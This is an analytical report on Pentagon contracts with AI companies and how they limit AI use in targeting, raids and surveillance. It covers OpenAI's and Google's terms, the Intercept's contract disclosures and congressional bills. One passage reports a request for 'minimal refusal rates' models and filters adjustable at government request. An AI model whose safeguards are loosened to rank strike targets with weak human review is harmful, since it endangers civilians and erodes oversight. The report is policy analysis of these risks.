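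The next experiment went much better. Nellis Air Force Base reported that 97 percent of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of human planners' plans. The colonel in charge said his team had seen no hallucinations, or invented information, Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January. The improvement is impressive, but the Air Force compared its best software with typical human results. Planners in at least the earlier exercise also received their targets in advance, so a viable plan could still send aircraft to a building that should not have been on the list.

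RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that the focus on targeting has hidden AI's growing role in logistics, training and translation. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 uses. The commentary warns that these tools also shape operations and that staff can come to rely on them too much.

The two American reports overlap more than their titles suggest. Toh and Ayoub accept that AI may help with supplies and maintenance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list risks including automation bias, poor data, and pressure to cut the time and people involved in decisions. They warn that staff may stop checking information because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". They also say AI's effect on civilian harm will depend largely on how well leaders introduce and supervise it.

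They disagree about how much proof the military needs before it uses a system in war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting new planning tools into command centres during real operations, so that users can report problems and engineers can fix them. Toh and Ayoub want the military to find faults in realistic but controlled tests first. Learning on the job may be an acceptable risk for ammunition deliveries, since staff can often correct a bad delivery plan. It is much harder to defend for a tool that helps decide what to bomb, such as the air-planning system, which would include the target list.

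## What the agreements allow and what Congress has asked

The raid on Caracas raised doubts about whether an AI company's rules have much effect in a secret operation, and the Minab strike about how carefully people check targets that software recommends. The May agreements could have addressed both, for example by requiring the software to show the age of every record behind a recommended target. None of the known terms does this, though most of the contract text remains secret.

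| Agreement | What outsiders have seen | Limit on weapons | Who controls the safety filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Excerpts the company published, and a partly redacted amendment | No "independently" directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Passages quoted in a press report | "Should not" serve autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must help adjust them at the government's request |
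| One unnamed company | An anonymous source's description | Human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously | Unknown |
| The others | The Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has disclosed the most about its agreement. The main clause, which it published on 28 February, lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". The Pentagon may not use them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. The clause therefore adds no prohibitions beyond those in existing rules.

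Those other rules put few limits on autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten written in consultation with an expert in national security law, found that only Pentagon policy regulates such weapons specifically, chiefly through the autonomy directive, which does not ban them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote that nothing in OpenAI's wording on autonomous weapons "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon's use. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted that passage in July.

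Policy can also change. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the date of the 2023 directive, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished part of the contract may specify which version of the policy applies.

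OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and that its own cleared staff will be "in the loop". This could matter more than the contract's wording, because OpenAI could block a use without first convincing anyone that the contract forbids it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, though critical of the deal, suggested that this might be the company's strongest argument. But these controls only help if OpenAI wants to block the use. Its three announced red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit", but not helping an officer choose targets.

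On 2 March, OpenAI added terms against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained that provision, because such a provision would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson's political group gets some of its money from Anthropic, so he was not neutral. Still, the two new clauses OpenAI published do not mention intelligence agencies.

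### Google's terms and the unnamed company's

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published their April agreement. Its known wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, whose report other outlets relayed. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the two sides agreed that the AI system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, explicitly including target selection, unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control. Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

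Google therefore seems to have given up much of the discretion that OpenAI says it kept. Axios called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's for this reason. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The "should not" in Google's contract does look weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause.

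The lack of a veto probably matters less than the filters, because a filter works on every request, while a company could use a veto only if it learned about a secret operation in time to stop it. Anthropic could not veto operations either, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The third set of terms has the least evidence behind it and is the hardest to judge. A person familiar with one company's agreement told AP (2026) that it called for human oversight of any mission in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. AP did not name the company but compared the language with assurances OpenAI had obtained earlier, which suggests that the company is not OpenAI. The oversight requirement may be the broadest of the three limits because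 it covers semi-autonomous action.

### A ranked target list and a raid plan

Suppose an officer gives a language model a list of 50 sites in Iran and asks which to strike first. The model ranks them, and the officer approves the top ten. In March, an unnamed defence official described a possible use much like this.

This is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which Just Security explains, because a person approved the targets. OpenAI's clause would not prohibit it because the model directs nothing independently. Google's wording does mention target selection, but the Pentagon could say that the officer's approval was the required oversight. The unnamed company's terms would probably allow it for the same reason.

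The reported passages of Google's agreement do not define "appropriate" oversight. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a ten-second glance at a list doesn't qualify, but Google cannot veto the operation on that ground.

Planners preparing a raid might use a model to summarise reports on a president's habits, compare helicopter routes and suggest a time, while soldiers fly the helicopters and make the arrest. The clauses on weapons and on surveillance of Americans would hardly apply to this use, and neither would Anthropic's two limits. Just Security notes that, according to Katrina Manson's book, the military had already used the AI system Maven in the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

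OpenAI's limit on intelligence agencies might affect a raid more than its limit on weapons would. If the contract contains the intelligence limit, the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before using ChatGPT to translate a guard's phone calls. But a planner at a military headquarters could presumably paste the agency's translation into the same model.

The limits don't cover either case because they apply to the final decision, and the model affects earlier steps by influencing which options a person sees and in what order. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of the agreements from Fudan University in China, argues that human judgment matters only when operators have enough information and time, real authority to say no, and records that others can examine later. A contract could require all of these without banning any use.

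Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that an operator with less than "a few seconds" becomes a rubber stamp. The rule might help against fast-moving drones, but it would not have helped at Minab, where the military had months to recheck a fixed site.

### What The Intercept's lawsuit revealed

In September, the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents mostly concern the contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, before the Venezuela raid and the Iran war. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included intelligence, logistics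 and "warfighting". All four contracts refer to refining models for "autonomous systems".

The companies were selling advice as well as software. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and threats, and they would comment on its AI strategy, train its staff and take part in crisis simulations. Google was to explain how adversaries use AI. The companies would also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. Her objection is sound, although the developers know things about their unreleased models that an outside assessor would not.

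OpenAI's amendment of 27 February made its models available on the classified networks. It also allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. An engineer at CENTCOM might notice a misuse that staff in California could not see, but would also be helping the war effort that the company is supposed to monitor from a distance. The government completely redacted the amendment's section on "System Oversight". The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

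The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's contract that describes "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that The Intercept received an earlier draft.

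A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the text below it is redacted.

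OpenAI may well be right about the draft. (The Intercept is suing the company over copyright, but that doesn't affect what the documents contain.) Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. Such models have innocent uses. An analyst who studies bomb-making manuals, for example, needs a model that will read them. But the ordinary ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. If officers now use ChatGPT for such work in Maven, the military version must refuse less often, and OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards would have made that use possible.

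### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote one letter to Hegseth and another to the heads of seven of the eight companies. Both are dated 6 July, and she alone signed them. She left out OpenAI, which she had written to in March.

Warren (2026) told Hegseth that the Pentagon had "forged ahead in expanding AI use", including in what she called Trump's "illegal war in Iran", while revealing nothing meaningful about contractual safeguards. This links the agreements to the war as parts of the same expansion. She did not claim that the war had led to the agreements, and neither letter mentions Venezuela. Her letter to Hegseth has ten numbered questions, several with many parts. Among other things, she asked:

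- for the full text of each contract, and whether the terms are identical for all eight companies
- whether the Pentagon offered any of them terms it had not offered Anthropic
- whether it uses AI in selecting targets "at any stage", with which tools, and how it checks the results
- how it decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate"
- how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models for the same job
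- why it chose Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr.

The question about target selection is the most useful for understanding the Iran war, because it covers recommendations as well as final decisions. She also asked how the terms xAI accepted in February, when it agreed to put Grok on classified systems, differed from those announced in May. She did not ask specifically about planning operations.

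Warren asked the companies how much their cleared staff can see of the military's queries and the models' answers, and whether they can stop a use that crosses a red line. They may often see very little. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the Minab strike, he said he did not know.

Senator Warren set a deadline of 20 July and asked Hegseth to reply in unclassified form as far as possible. She also urged the seven companies to publish their full contracts (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). The contracts for classified networks were still largely secret in September, when The Intercept was waiting for the government to produce them.

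### The Pentagon's case and its changing rules

The Pentagon says existing law and its own oversight are enough. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that mass surveillance of Americans needs no further restriction because law and policy already forbid it, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. TechSpot reported that the department has described both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as illegal and asked companies to trust its oversight. Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM has promised that humans will always make the final targeting decisions.

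There is a good argument for this position. The law of war binds officers regardless of the software they use, and voters can remove a government but not an AI company's board. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon, also worries about private companies making wartime decisions that "are ultimately state obligations". If eight suppliers each had different rules about targets, a headquarters that switched models might find a previously permitted request forbidden.

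The claim about autonomous weapons is too strong. Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using them. The Minab strike is a problem for the claim about human decisions, because a person very probably approved it. The law requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify how recent a satellite image must be or how many people must look at it. The military sets such details in its own policies, which the administration has been rewriting.

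Michael told a Senate hearing in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to the Fudan analysis. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than had been anticipated when the existing directive was written. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum, which included tests for "high-impact" uses. The new memorandum calls for respect for civil liberties but gives no details, according to Just Security. A fuller framework was due in September.

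The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned its clients that the new memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A supplier that objected to several uses might fear losing its contract, so the company terms described above may be even weaker in practice. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

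The Pentagon may already have changed its targeting rules. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* cites a 25 June Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it. In that account, commanders no longer have to approve every engagement in advance. They instead supervise AI recommendations, watch for civilians and can veto a strike, sometimes with only seconds to do so.

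This evidence calls for caution because SoftwareSeni is a software company's blog and the doctrine is unreleased. The change could apply mainly to defences against incoming missiles, where people have long supervised automatic weapons, or it could extend to strikes on buildings. If it does extend to buildings, it contradicts Cooper's promise and would weaken OpenAI's clause, which bars the models from directing weapons independently only where law, regulation or policy requires human control.

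Vice President JD Vance told an audience at the Air Force Academy that service members should not concede their decision-making to AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. At a Senate hearing the day before the May announcement, Hegseth instead emphasized areas in which AI gives the military an advantage, including "targeting cycles," as Lee reported.

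### AI targeting in the annual defence bill

Most proposals in Congress are attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill and one of the few that Congress treats as certain to pass. The act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. This requirement could eventually answer Warren's question about comparing models, but it does not restrict targeting.

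Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put many of their ideas into its bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

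The committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail about what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses. If these duties cover decision-support software like Maven, they would be the most useful response yet to Minab, because investigators could see what information led to a recommendation. The text would also forbid using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise, the committee largely supports the Pentagon's plans and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

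The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee also approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would prevent the military from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed the amendment alongside the reported use of Claude in the Maduro raid. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, but Kelly voted against it, partly because Trump had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

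Requiring a person in the chain would not change much in the two cases above, since both already have one. The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed but addresses those cases more directly. It would require the Pentagon to extend the autonomy directive to target selection and mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a potential "big change". But the Pentagon would write the new rules itself, and Liang found that the House text defers to the Pentagon more than the Senate's does. A proposed amendment on the U.S. House of Representatives website also covers AI that can recommend targets, but only when the AI operates without meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment.

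By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Combining the two bills would cover more than either does alone, because the House text names the relevant uses and the Senate text specifies the records and controls. The public might still see little of the result, since records explaining a strike in a war like the one on Iran would probably be classified.
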